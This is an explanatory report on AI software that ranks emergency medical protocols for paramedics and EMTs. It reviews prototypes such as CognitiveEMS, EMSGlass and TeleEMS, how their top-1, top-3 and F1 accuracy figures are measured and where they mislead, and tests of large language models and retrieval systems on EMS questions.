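# AI protocol recommendation for first responders: when to trust the top-ranked suggestion

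## What a protocol recommender does and what its ranked list means

Emergency medical services (EMS) are the organisations and staff that treat patients before they reach hospital. In the United States, most responders on scene are emergency medical technicians (EMTs) and paramedics rather than physicians. They follow protocols, each of which is a physician-approved set of steps for one kind of emergency, such as cardiac arrest or opioid overdose. A protocol recommender is software that ranks these protocols by how well they fit the facts gathered so far about a patient. Research prototypes use the crew's speech, sometimes with vital signs and camera images, and display the best match while the crew is still on the call.

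In a hypothetical case, a 54-year-old man sits at his desk at work, confused and sweating, with slurred speech and a bottle of tablets beside him. Low blood sugar, a stroke and a drug overdose can all look like this, and they need different treatment.

### The course of a call

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 EMS clinicians across the United States and divided an emergency response into ten stages, from the dispatch call to the reports and review afterward. Dispatchers have their own protocols for questioning callers and deciding what to send, separate from the treatment protocols that the crew follows. Priority Dispatch (2026), which sells dispatch protocols, says tens of thousands of dispatchers worldwide use them.

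Crews often receive poor information. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians described messages that change as they pass from caller to dispatcher to ambulance, and one had repeatedly gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. For the man at his desk, the dispatch note might read "possible stroke". During the drive, some crews look up the protocol they expect to need, so they may have a first guess before they see the patient.

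On arrival, the crew checks the scene for hazards, looks for immediate threats to life and then assesses the patient in detail. For this patient, they take his history, measure his pulse, breathing, blood pressure and blood glucose, and check his pupils and the strength of his face and arms. This seldom produces a firm diagnosis. For *Enhancing Prehospital Decision-Making*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 responders in the urban north-east of the United States, who said that without scanners or laboratory tests they mostly rule conditions out. One called the method "physical exam and educated guesswork". The glucose reading matters so much for this patient because the crew can get it in under a minute, but cannot see a clot in the brain.

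The crew treats the man according to the chosen protocol and keeps reassessing him in the ambulance. If he receives sugar and his speech clears, low blood sugar was probably the whole explanation. If his glucose returns to normal but his right arm stays weak, the crew has to reconsider stroke. At the hospital, the crew gives staff a spoken account, hands over the patient, and completes a patient care report with the narrative, vital signs and treatments.

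### Who writes the protocols

The United States has no single binding set of treatment protocols. Regional or local bodies write them, and an agency's medical director, the physician responsible for its clinical care, approves them. The City of Fort Worth publishes a regional book that groups protocols under headings such as trauma, cardiac, environmental and medical, and lists stroke under medical. Protocols also change. San Francisco EMS Agency's *EMSAC July EMSAC Public Comments* contains comments on draft policies and replies from the agency and its medical director, including on what paramedics should learn about blood products during transfers between hospitals.

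These differences limit what a recommender can offer. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Jin, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice among more than 100 protocols. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues, 2024) uses 43 protocol labels in the records of one urban ambulance agency and the guidelines of one Virginia region. Software that can only rank a fixed set of labels will never suggest a protocol outside that set, however well it fits. Even when a label such as "stroke" is correct, the crew still has to follow its own agency's version of the steps.

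When the protocols don't settle what to do, a crew can call a physician, a service known as online medical control. Fort Worth's crews use it for advice outside the protocols and whenever a protocol requires a call. The wait can be long, which matters when a patient's brain is short of glucose. One responder told Bai and colleagues of waits of up to 20 minutes because a single physician was covering several areas, and added that acting without the consultation could get a crew into trouble.

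### From speech to a ranked list

Weerasinghe and colleagues describe the processing steps in CognitiveEMS, a prototype from the University of Virginia. A microphone in a pair of smart glasses streams the crew's speech to a small computer nearby. A speech-recognition model converts the audio to text in four-second pieces, and each new piece is added to the text already collected, so the input grows as the call goes on.

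A small language model then converts the text into numerical features. The software combines these with a graph, built by hand from the regional guidelines, that links each protocol to its symptoms, drugs and procedures. The output is one raw number *z* for every protocol. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts each number into a confidence score between 0 and 1, and sorting the scores gives the ranked list. The glasses show the responder only the name of the top protocol, without the runner-up or the gap between their scores. This choice matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

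Suppose the paramedic says, "54-year-old male, confused, sweating, slurred speech, pill bottle on the desk." The invented scores below show how a good list should change after a glucose reading that is very low in one case and normal in the other.

| Protocol | Before the reading | Glucose 38 mg/dL (very low) | Glucose 110 mg/dL (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
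| Overdose | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Before the blood sugar reading, stroke ranks first by a small margin. A low reading should move low blood sugar to the top of the list, and a normal reading should nearly rule it out. Neither result rules out overdose, because the tablets are still on the desk. If they are diabetes tablets and he took too many, the overdose caused the low blood sugar and both protocols apply.

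CognitiveEMS scores each protocol separately, so the scores do not add up to 1. A score of 0.62 for stroke does not mean that the other protocols' scores total 0.38. Two protocols can both score high, which suits a patient with two problems.

A reading helps only if it reaches the software. CognitiveEMS chooses protocols from the transcript alone, so somebody has to say "thirty-eight" aloud and the speech model has to transcribe it correctly. EMSGlass, a smart-glasses prototype by Jin and colleagues, takes vital signs, including glucose, as numbers and uses its camera to detect pills and alcohol. It stores the features it has already computed from speech, so when a new reading arrives, it processes only that reading before updating the suggestion. This saves considerable time because a single call can produce up to 30 sets of vital signs.

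It is less clear whether the extra input improves the choice. In a test on 123,803 records from the US national EMS database, the best text-only models ranked the right protocol first in about 77% of cases. Models given only vital signs did so in at most 45%, and models given both again reached 77%. One likely reason is that the text included the "primary impression", the crew's conclusion about the patient, which a responder would normally have reached after seeing the glucose reading. Glucose also decides only a minority of calls, so an average over all calls could hide a gain for patients like the man at his desk. The result does not show how well the recommender would reorder the list halfway through his assessment.

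### What the accuracy figures count

Researchers usually test a recommender by comparing its list with the protocol the crew entered in the patient care report. A suggestion therefore counts as correct when it matches the crew's choice, which is usually a good guide to the right treatment but can be wrong.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first-ranked protocol is correct. Top-3 accuracy is the share in which a correct protocol is among the first three. If the first suggestion is correct on seven calls out of ten, and a correct one is among the first three on nine, top-1 accuracy is 0.7 and top-3 accuracy is 0.9. On the other two of those nine calls, the correct protocol is ranked second or third. The call for the man at his desk, before his low reading, would have been one of these. Top-3 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy. A high top-3 figure means the shortlist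 is useful, but the responder still has to choose from it, so the figure is no evidence for showing only one protocol.

F1 scores deal with a different weakness, which is that common emergencies can swamp rare ones. For any one protocol, count the correct suggestions (TP), the false suggestions (FP) and the cases missed (FN). Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which is 1 for a perfect record and 0 if the software never gets that protocol right. Macro F1 works this out for each protocol and takes the plain average, so a rare protocol counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 adds up the counts over all protocols first and applies the formula once, so the common ones dominate.

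If 90 of 100 calls are for chest pain and 10 are for low blood sugar, software that always suggests chest pain makes 90 correct suggestions and 10 false ones. Its F1 for chest pain is 0.95, because it misses none of those calls, and its F1 for low blood sugar is 0, because it misses all 10. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.47. Micro F1 pools the 90 correct suggestions, 10 false ones and 10 misses and comes to 0.90, the same as top-1 accuracy. A buyer who saw only micro F1 and top-1 accuracy would not learn that the software suggested the wrong protocol for every patient with low blood sugar.

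F1 also requires a cut-off above which a score counts as a suggestion, which Weerasinghe and colleagues set at 0.5. In the invented example, stroke and low blood sugar both score above 0.5 before the glucose reading. If low blood sugar is the true answer, F1 counts one correct suggestion and one false one, whereas top-1 accuracy counts a miss.

Each confidence score applies to one suggestion on one call. A score of 0.94 may not mean a 94% chance of being right, because the sigmoid function doesn't guarantee that scores match actual success rates. Of 100 suggestions that score 0.94, for example, only 80 might be correct. Researchers call the match between scores and success rates calibration, and it has to be tested separately.

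All of these measures simplify the call. The records that Weerasinghe and colleagues used carry 1.2 protocols each on average, so if no record had more than two, one in five had a second. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure whether the software found that second protocol. The right protocol can also change during the call, as it would if the man's glucose recovered but his arm did not. A label taken from a finished report covers the whole call, so a suggestion that matches it may still have been wrong or premature in the second minute.

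### Prototypes, and the tools that crews have in 2026

The earliest recommenders used hand-written rules, such as one that proposes the low-blood-sugar protocol when a reading falls below a set value. Next came behaviour trees, which *Behavior Trees as a Representation for Medical Procedures* (Hannaford, Bly and colleagues, 2018) describes as a graphical language from video games that clinicians can read and check, and in which small procedures combine into larger ones. With both rules and trees, experts have to encode every protocol by hand and do it again after each revision. Small language models such as the one in CognitiveEMS learn from past records instead and can run without a network connection, but it is harder to see why they rank one protocol above another. The latest systems use large language models. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*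 (2025) adapts one with eight billion parameters to turn noisy emergency speech into standard symptom terms, and *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025) uses retrieved reference text to help a model answer EMS questions.

These are research systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) funded the Virginia work, and its project page, *Cognitive Assistant Systems for Emergency Response*, presents suggestions drawn from live audio as the aim of a project that dates from 2017. Seven years later, Weerasinghe and colleagues wrote that their system needed refinement and further evaluation before use in training or on real incidents. Jin and colleagues tried theirs with six EMTs. The wider field was no further along when Chee, Chee and colleagues (2023) reviewed it in *Artificial intelligence and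 machine learning in prehospital emergency care*. Of the 106 studies they covered, only one was a randomised trial, and two concerned support for treatment decisions.

The protocol apps that agencies already buy help crews look up a protocol rather than choose one. OneDose (2026) sells an app that combines protocol guidance, drug dosing and documentation, and in May it announced a link that sends the data into a widely used patient-record system. First Due, another maker of record software, had announced a similar link in January. Neither vendor's announcement mentions ranking protocols from the crew's speech or gives an accuracy figure. Some of the responders whom Bai and colleagues interviewed paid for similar apps themselves, and found them useful mainly once they knew what to look for. Such an app can open the stroke protocol in seconds, but the crew treating the confused man must still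 decide whether that is the right protocol.

Most AI use in EMS happens away from the patient. The clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed seldom used AI tools in the field, though a few searched medical literature with specialised ones during treatment or transport. Clinicians used general chatbots after the call, for study and reports. FDIC's *Shaping the Future of EMS*, a session at a fire-service conference in April 2026, listed documentation, quality review, training and clinical insight as the uses in active EMS systems. WVXU's *How an Ohio fire department used AI to improve emergency care* (2026) describes a rural department whose software analysed past runs, identified chest pain as a weak area and issued short training to individual responders. The man who introduced the system says care then improved, but WVXU gives no figures to support this.

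None of these accounts describes crews choosing protocols on live calls from a machine-ranked list. In *Meet your new partner*, a June column for the trade site EMS1, Cebollero (2026) still asked readers to imagine an assistant that loads the relevant protocol.

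## Tests on patient records and recorded speech: top-1 against top-3 accuracy

Because crews do not yet use protocol recommenders on live calls, researchers measure accuracy on finished patient care reports and on recordings. In the main tests, the right protocol ranks first in roughly 60% to 80% of cases and is among the first three in 70% to 95%. Accuracy is highest on tidy written records and lowest on speech, which is what a crew would give the software.

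### Eight protocols and rule-made labels

Shu, Preum and colleagues (2019), in *A Behavior Tree Cognitive Assistant System for Emergency Medical Services*, ran an early test of this kind at the University of Virginia. They had 8,302 call records from a busy urban ambulance agency and considered eight common protocols. Their system searches the text for medical concepts, such as a symptom or an illness in the patient's history, and notes whether the text affirms or denies each one. Responders on the project rated how relevant each concept was to each protocol, from 0 to 3, and the system turns those ratings into weights that add up to 1. It then compares the patient's findings, *T*, with each protocol's weights, *P*:

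S = (T · P) / (|T| |P|)

This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the findings match the weights in proportion and 0 when the two have nothing in common.

In the example of the confused man at his desk, the crew might mention confusion, sweating and slurred speech. With invented weights for those three concepts of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for low blood sugar, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for stroke, low blood sugar scores 0.89 and stroke 0.85. If nobody mentions the sweating, low blood sugar falls to 0.65 and stroke rises to 0.94, so omitting one observation reverses their order.

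The system's top three suggestions included the right protocol for 89.0% of 3,657 labelled records. Shu and colleagues give no top-1 figure for protocols. There were only eight protocols, so three random picks would include the right one 37.5% of the time, and always naming the three most common would probably do better.

The labels also made the task easier. A responder with advanced life support training wrote rules for each of the eight protocols and used them to screen out records that were ambiguous or belonged elsewhere. For example, a record counted as an opioid overdose only if the crew had given naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids, and had recorded overdose as their impression. Only 44% of the records received a label. The man at his desk, with low blood sugar and a bottle of tablets, might well have been screened out. An overdose that the crew failed to recognise could not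 be labelled as one, because the patient would not have received naloxone. The remaining cases were mostly clear ones, where responders least need advice.

The system also received the full narrative that the crew wrote after the call, together with the vital signs, so it did not have to transcribe speech or handle facts as they emerged. Shu and colleagues left testing on partial, streaming information for future work.

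Even with these advantages, about one list in nine lacked the right protocol. Some errors arose when the software matched words to the wrong concept, such as treating any abnormal breathing sound as wheezing. It also made mistakes with negation, which determines whether "no chest pain" counts as chest pain. Other errors came from the hand-set weights, and some from records with missing vital signs. On a live call, a crew could fill in missing vital signs by taking the readings and saying them aloud.

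### Weighing errors by risk

A plain count of errors gives a needless blanket the same weight as a needless dose of fentanyl. Shu and colleagues tried to correct for this at the next step, where the software turns protocols into suggested treatments. Their behaviour tree runs the top three protocols at once, checks each one's conditions against the patient's findings and suggests the treatments whose conditions hold. The confidence in each suggestion is the confidence in the protocol multiplied by the confidence in the findings that led to it. The system drops any suggestion with a confidence below 0.1.

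The researchers then sorted the treatments into four classes, with risk scores from 1 to 4. For each case they calculated

risk = Σ (confidence × risk score of each wrong or missed treatment) / (number of treatments the crew gave),

and averaged the result over all cases. If a crew gave two treatments and the software wrongly added one with a risk score of 4, the case would score 1.0 at a confidence of 0.5, but only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1.

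On 1,000 test records, the behaviour tree averaged 0.34. The best comparison model using only signs and symptoms, a standard statistical classifier trained on past records, averaged 0.44. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72, so the behaviour tree made about as many errors but assigned lower confidence to the dangerous ones.

That may not make a patient much safer. The behaviour tree multiplies several numbers that are at most 1, so its confidences tend to be low, which shrinks the penalty for every error. Shu and colleagues also don't explain what confidence they assign to a missed treatment. If it is zero, failing to suggest a drug that the patient urgently needed carries no penalty on this scale. The comparison also concerns treatments, so it is weak evidence of whether the first-ranked protocol was right.

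The same experiment shows how tests on finished records can overstate accuracy. When the researchers gave the classifier the full narrative instead of only the signs and symptoms, its F1 rose to 0.90 and its risk score fell to 0.24, both better than the behaviour tree's. The narratives often named the treatments that the crew had given, so the model could simply pick them out of the text. This is called leakage, which means that the input contains information that would not exist yet at the moment of decision. Shu and colleagues recognised the problem and based their comparison on the models without it. Leakage is harder to spot in tests of protocol choice, because a narrative can give away the protocol without naming it. For example, the word "naloxone" strongly suggests the overdose protocol.

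### Forty-three protocols in 100 calls

Weerasinghe and colleagues evaluated their CognitiveEMS model on a harder task, with 43 protocol labels and 4,417 reports from one urban agency. They trained it on 70% of the reports, tested it on the rest and averaged the results of three such tests. Top-1 accuracy was 0.765 and top-3 accuracy was 0.904. Three random picks from 43 protocols would include the correct one 7% of the time, so the top-3 result is much stronger than the similar figure from the eight-protocol test.

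In 100 calls like these, the right protocol would rank first in about 76, second or third in 14, and outside the top three in 10. A responder shown only the top suggestion would get a wrong one on 24 calls. With three suggestions, the responder would have the right protocol on the list in 90 calls, but in 14 of those would have to recognise it even though a wrong one ranked higher.

These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The reports describe the crew's treatments as well as their findings, and the model's graph links drugs and procedures to protocols, so a report that mentions a drug contains a clue that a crew could not supply two minutes into the call. Weerasinghe and colleagues report no test with the treatments removed, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The test reports also came from the same agency as the training reports, with the same abbreviations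 and local habits, and accuracy could be much lower at another agency.

The software also performed unevenly across protocols. Micro F1 was 0.756, but macro F1, which gives rare protocols the same weight as common ones, was only 0.499. If the 20 most common protocols each had an F1 of 0.8, for example, the other 23 would have to average about 0.24, which is the score for finding 2 out of 10 true cases while making 5 false suggestions. The real split may differ, since the researchers report only averages, but some protocols must score well below 0.5 if the common ones score well above it.

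Rare protocols are hard to learn and also hard to test. A test set of 30 per cent of the 4,417 reports contains about 1,325 reports. At 1.2 protocols per report, that is about 1,600 labels, or an average of 37 per protocol, but rare protocols have far fewer. If a protocol has five test cases, missing one lowers the share found by 20 percentage points.

Weerasinghe and colleagues made progress on this problem, and their results show why top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to performance on rare emergencies. A small medical language model on its own reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.679 and a macro F1 of only 0.171. They then trained it on groups of similar protocols, such as the adult and child versions of the seizure protocol, and used a simple age rule to choose between the versions. They also added the guideline graph to give the model some knowledge of protocols with few training examples. With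 both changes, top-1 accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points, while macro F1 nearly tripled. A buyer who looked only at top-1 accuracy would have missed most of the improvement for rare protocols. The age rule works only if somebody has said the patient's age aloud.

### Short phrases and long narratives

How the text is written affects accuracy as much as the model does. *EMSAssist* (2023) describes a voice assistant for phones that converts a responder's speech to text and ranks protocols with MobileBERT, a language model small enough to run on the phone. Its developers' code repository gives a top-5 accuracy above 96% but no top-1 or top-3 figure. Top-1 accuracy could be much lower, and five protocol names are a lot to read while treating a patient. The repository also gives a target of five seconds per answer, and a recorded demonstration took 4.6 seconds.

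Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that EMSAssist takes strings of medical terms and symptom phrases as input, whereas crews talk in sentences. A patient might describe feeling "a ton of bricks" on the chest without saying "chest pain". When they retrained the EMSAssist model on their own reports, its top-1 accuracy was 0.226 and its top-3 accuracy 0.439.

MobileBERT did very well, however, on the 123,803 national records that Jin and colleagues used for the EMSGlass smart glasses, reaching 0.77 for top-1, 0.94 for top-3 and 0.97 for top-5. Those records offered many times more training examples, and their input was a few short fields for symptoms and impressions instead of a free narrative. Weerasinghe and colleagues were also retraining a competitor's model, and researchers have less reason to perfect a rival's system than their own. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model together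 with the kind of text it received, so a buyer whose crews speak in full sentences learns little from a score on symptom fields.

The short fields raise the leakage problem again, because two of the four fields that Jin and colleagues joined together record the crew's own impressions. If a crew has already written "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar), choosing the matching protocol mostly requires looking it up.

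The national test also used an unusual selection of calls. Jin and colleagues drew on a database of more than 54 million events from 2023 and kept only those with the symptom, vital-sign, protocol and medicine data they needed, about one in 440. Complete records may come from more careful crews or from calls where the crew had time to write everything down. Chaotic calls with incomplete records were unlikely to be included, though advice might be most useful on those calls.

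Jin and colleagues then added facts about the scene. On 3,005 further records that included whether alcohol or pills were present, their best models reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.72 and a top-3 accuracy of 0.91. On a sample of 50 texts from that set, top-1 accuracy was 0.70 from text alone, 0.72 with vital signs added and 0.76 with the scene facts as well. An improvement makes sense, since a bottle of pills suggests an overdose, but the rise from 0.70 to 0.76 is three more correct predictions out of 50.

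### The crew's choice as the answer key

All of these tests score the software by whether it agrees with the crew, so they can't show it doing better than the crew. If a crew mistook a stroke for low blood sugar, the test would count a suggestion of stroke as an error and a repeat of the crew's mistake as a success. Software that learns from past reports will tend to pick up crews' common mistakes along with their good habits.

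Shu and colleagues had a similar problem in their work on treatments. The responders they consulted considered some suggestions reasonable even though the crew had not carried them out. A crew may skip a treatment that the protocol allows because the hospital is close or the equipment is not at hand, and the suggestion is then marked wrong when compared with the record. The records are also often incomplete or inconsistent, because crews write them by hand after a tiring call.

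Agreement with the crew also doesn't show how often the software would have helped. The 76 calls in 100 on which CognitiveEMS ranked the right protocol first may be mostly ones that any paramedic finds easy. To find out whether it helps, researchers would need to know how often crews choose the wrong protocol without it, and whether it suggests the right one on those calls. The tests can't show this because they treat the crew's choice as correct every time.

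Researchers could build a better answer key from hospital diagnoses, although a crew can follow the right protocol for a patient whose diagnosis turns out to be something else. They could also ask several physicians to choose protocols for a sample of reports without seeing the crew's choice. None of the tests described here used either method, so the 0.765 from the Virginia reports is a rate of agreement with one agency's crews, and nobody knows how many of the disagreements were the crews' own errors.

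### From text to speech

Using speech instead of written reports adds transcription errors. Researchers measure these with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Weerasinghe and colleagues tuned Whisper, an openly available speech model from OpenAI, on emergency speech. Some of that speech was synthetic, made by having a language model write lines containing rare drugs and symptoms and a voice generator read them out. The smaller version of the tuned model had a word error rate of 0.152 on short clips and 0.290 on longer recordings fed in four seconds at a time. The higher rate means more than one error for every four words spoken.

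They then tested the whole chain on ten recordings from an EMS agency. The table gives the results on the small portable computer that would accompany the smart glasses.

| Speech model | Word error rate | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.301 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Tuned on human speech only | 0.290 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Tuned on human and synthetic speech | 0.290 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

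Tuning slightly reduced transcription errors, but the untuned model led to the best protocol choices. The top-3 accuracy of 0.800 in the paper's abstract matches the untuned model's result on this computer, while the abstract's word error rate of 0.290 is from the tuned model. On a more powerful server, the model with the fewest transcription errors gave the best top-3 accuracy, 0.85, but an untuned model had higher top-1 accuracy, 0.65 compared with 0.60.

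Ten recordings are too few to rank these models. If the software gets 8 out of 10 right, a 95% interval for its true accuracy (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so it could be right on about half of calls or on nearly all of them. For 6 out of 10, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83. Each recording should also change accuracy by 0.10, but the researchers do not explain how they got figures such as 0.65 or 0.75.

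The recordings were easier than live speech in one important respect, because the responder was speaking after the incident, already knew what had happened and summed it up in order. In the trial closest to actual use, Weerasinghe and colleagues also acted out eight emergencies with a dummy patient, sending the software four seconds of speech at a time, as on a real call. These conversations contained too little detail about the incident for the protocol model to work as intended. The researchers report that its performance was low but give no figure, and they left protocol choice out of that test.

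The portable computer was also barely fast enough to keep up with speech, taking 3.78 seconds on average to process four seconds of audio and update the suggestion. A device that needed more than four seconds would fall steadily further behind.

Jin and colleagues found that speech input reduced accuracy much less, but they tested much simpler material. Five people read 50 symptom texts aloud into a studio microphone and Google Glass smart glasses. With the larger Whisper models, the complete system's top-1 accuracy fell from 0.76 on the original text to 0.73 or 0.74, and top-3 accuracy held steady. Reading standard medical phrases aloud in a quiet room is close to the best case for a speech model.

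The microphone in the glasses cuts off high frequencies, which raised the word error rate of a small Whisper model from 0.139 to 0.315. A model about twenty times larger reduced it to 0.056 for one speaker on the same glasses, but that model does not fit in the memory of the glasses or the phone used in the test. To use it, the crew would have to carry a second computer and keep it in wireless range. Six EMTs who tried the full system in a simulated emergency rated its recommendations above 4 out of 5 on average for clarity and correctness. In interviews, EMTs mentioned occasional mismatched recommendations, and one doubted that the glasses would stay on during a real trail rescue.

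### Conversations with a caller

TeleEMS, the system in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, suggests a protocol earlier, while the ambulance is still on the way and a bystander is describing the patient by video call. Its developers removed information step by step from about 95,000 national records to imitate what would be known at that point. With all the recorded symptoms, top-1 accuracy was 0.79 and top-3 accuracy was 0.95. These fell to 0.73 and 0.88 with only the primary symptoms, which the developers assumed a bystander could report.

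That assumption is generous. One of the paper's examples of a primary symptom is "ARDS" (acute respiratory distress syndrome), a hospital diagnosis that depends on imaging and blood-oxygen measurements. Few bystanders would use the term. Where the records contain entries like this, the software still receives a professional's conclusion, even though the crew has supposedly not arrived.

The developers wrote 42 conversations between a caller and an EMT, each built around two symptoms from a real record. When the system received only the symptoms, top-1 accuracy was 0.67 and top-3 accuracy was 0.88. When the same symptoms were mixed with ordinary talk, top-1 accuracy fell to 0.60 and top-3 accuracy to 0.76, or about three more misses out of 42 for top-1 and five more for top-3. The sample is again small, and the 95% interval for the top-1 accuracy of 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.73. Four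 volunteers later recorded the conversations on three devices, which produced 480 recordings, but these repeat the same 40 conversations and don't show how the system would perform in other emergencies.

Most of this loss was avoidable. The developers had a language model extract the symptoms from each transcript and rewrite them in standard terms before the ranking step. This raised top-3 accuracy on recorded speech from at most 0.75 to between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.90 when a person extracted the symptoms.

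The gain seems to come more from the extraction step than from any particular model. On one set of transcripts, the developers' model reproduced the symptoms exactly in 89% of cases, against 57% for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. The developers' model had an advantage in that comparison because the symptom phrases in its training data came from transcripts of the same 480 recordings. Yet the two models led to almost the same top-3 accuracy in protocol selection, 0.89 and 0.88. Small errors in wording apparently make little difference to the ranking as long as the main symptom is extracted.

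This may also help explain why better transcription did not consistently improve protocol choice in the tests by Weerasinghe and colleagues. The word error rate counts a mangled "okay" the same as a mangled "seizure". The TeleEMS developers found that some speech models with many errors overall still preserved the symptoms, while others with few errors lost them. For an agency choosing a system, the error rate on symptoms, drugs and numbers is more useful than the overall rate.

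Rare events were a problem for this system too. TeleEMS also recommends procedures, and on 19,000 test records with only the primary symptoms, its micro F1 for procedures was 0.66 and its macro F1 was 0.22. Its developers argue that it can already support common procedures such as giving oxygen, though these are also the ones crews are least likely to forget.

### When the first suggestion is wrong

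A responder who rejects the first suggestion needs to know whether the next two are worth considering. The published figures allow an estimate. The share of wrong first suggestions for which the right protocol comes second or third is

(top-3 − top-1) / (1 − top-1).

For the Virginia reports, this is 0.139 / 0.235, or 59%.

| System and input | Top-1 | Top-3 | Right protocol second or third, when the first is wrong |
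|---|---|---|---|
| TeleEMS, all recorded symptoms | 0.79 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Jin and colleagues, symptoms and crew impressions | 0.77 | 0.94 | 74% |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues, finished reports | 0.765 | 0.904 | 59% |
| TeleEMS, primary symptoms only | 0.73 | 0.88 | 56% |
| TeleEMS, 42 written conversations | 0.60 | 0.76 | 40% |
| Weerasinghe and colleagues, ten spoken narratives, fully tuned model | 0.60 | 0.75 | 38% |

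The systems, protocol sets and sample sizes differ, and the last two rows rest on very few cases. Still, top-1 and top-3 accuracy both fall as the input gets closer to what is available early in a call. When the first suggestion is wrong, the correct protocol is second or third on the list about three in four times with complete symptom fields, but less than half the time with conversations or spoken narratives. A responder who has ruled out the first protocol therefore cannot assume that one of the other two is correct.

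A longer list recovers more of these cases. On the 42 conversations, the right protocol was among the first five 90% of the time, up from 76% for the first three, but someone then has to read five names and judge which fits the patient. CognitiveEMS sends only the first name to the glasses, so the relevant figure for the wearer is the top-1 accuracy of 0.60 to 0.65, measured on ten past calls, rather than the top-3 figure of 0.80 in the abstract.

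## Tests of large language models on emergency care

A ranking model such as the one in CognitiveEMS only scores each name on a fixed list of protocols, so it can pick the wrong protocol but cannot alter the steps inside one. A large language model writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next word or word fragment. Given the facts about the confused man at his desk, it can name the low-blood-sugar protocol and list what to do, but it can also omit a step, merge two protocols or change a dose in text that reads just as smoothly.

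In tests so far, language models have recognised emergencies more reliably than they have reproduced the full treatment. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times each on five written cases, including an opioid overdose and a near-drowning. Both models scored the full 2 points for diagnosis and for judging urgency. GPT-4o averaged 1.3 for completeness and Claude 1.5, and GPT-4o scored 1.6 for consistency. Both models are old by 2026 standards and five cases are too few to prove much, but larger tests suggest the same pattern.

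### How retrieval works, and where errors enter

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to make a language model follow a particular document. Before the model answers, the software looks up relevant text and adds it to the question. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* describes such a system, which a University of Virginia team built to answer questions about EMS.

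The software first splits its reference documents into passages. The Virginia team used passages of 512 tokens (words or word fragments), each overlapping the next by 128 tokens. A split in the wrong place can separate a dose from the warning about which patients must not have the drug.

The software then turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage with similar wording can still come from the wrong protocol. Peter Antevy, an EMS medical director in Florida, gives ketamine as an example in *The Case Against an AI Chatbot in EMS*, published by Handtevy, a company he founded that sells a competing product. In a typical agency's protocols, ketamine appears under pain, agitation and sedation before placing a breathing tube, with different doses and routes. A search for "ketamine dose" matches all three.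 Adult and child versions of a protocol also share much of their wording, so a question about a five-year-old can bring up the adult passage.

A retrieved passage can match the question but come from a source that doesn't apply to the crew. The Virginia team's library included regional documents from Virginia, a drug guide from Rhode Island, a medication manual from Delaware and a Red Cross textbook from 2017. That mixture is reasonable for a national exam, but a crew in Texas could receive Delaware's dose. Sources can also become outdated, since experts typically revise advanced life support guidelines every five years, according to *Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment*. The library also had no labels for certification level, so a search could return a paramedic's procedure to an EMT who isn't allowed to perform it.

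Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can paraphrase it incorrectly and give a wrong answer.

The Virginia team tested the search separately on 100 questions, using a language model as the judge. With plain retrieval, the first passage was relevant to 44% of the questions and supported at least part of the answer for only 25%. Among the first ten passages, at least one was relevant for 78% of questions, and at least one supported part of the answer for 67%. This gap resembles the one between top-1 and top-3 accuracy. The team compensated by giving the answering model 32 passages at a time, but only about a third of the first ten were relevant, so the model had to find the useful text among a lot of other material.

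Another approach is to classify the emergency first and then retrieve the matching instructions. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergency calls in which one language model played the caller and another the dispatcher. After each turn, a classifier assigned the call to one of 32 complaints, or to "Lack of Information" if the evidence was too thin, and the software retrieved the instructions for that complaint. This avoids mixing passages from different protocols, but the instructions retrieved depend entirely on the classifier's first choice. Four physicians rated 100 of the calls and found that the dispatcher model had given advice in 91% of them. Because no real callers took part, the test is weak evidence of how the system would perform with frightened people on bad phone lines.

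### Exam questions

The Virginia team built EMSQA to measure whether retrieval improves answers. It contains about 24,300 multiple-choice questions from 17 sources of practice material for the US national certification exams. The questions cover ten subject areas and four certification levels, from emergency medical responder to paramedic. About 18,600 came from free sites. The other 5,700 or so came from subscription sites, and the team used all of them for testing.

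Without retrieved text, OpenAI's o3 answered 92.4% of the free test questions correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.4%. Among models that an agency could run on its own computers, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 83.6% and Llama 3.3 scored 81.7%. OpenBioLLM, a 70-billion-parameter model specialised for medicine, scored 57.7%, so medical specialisation does not guarantee accuracy. Current models would probably do better than any of these. However, the models may have memorised some answers, because the free questions were on open websites and could have been in the training data, and the team did not test o3 or Gemini on the subscription questions.

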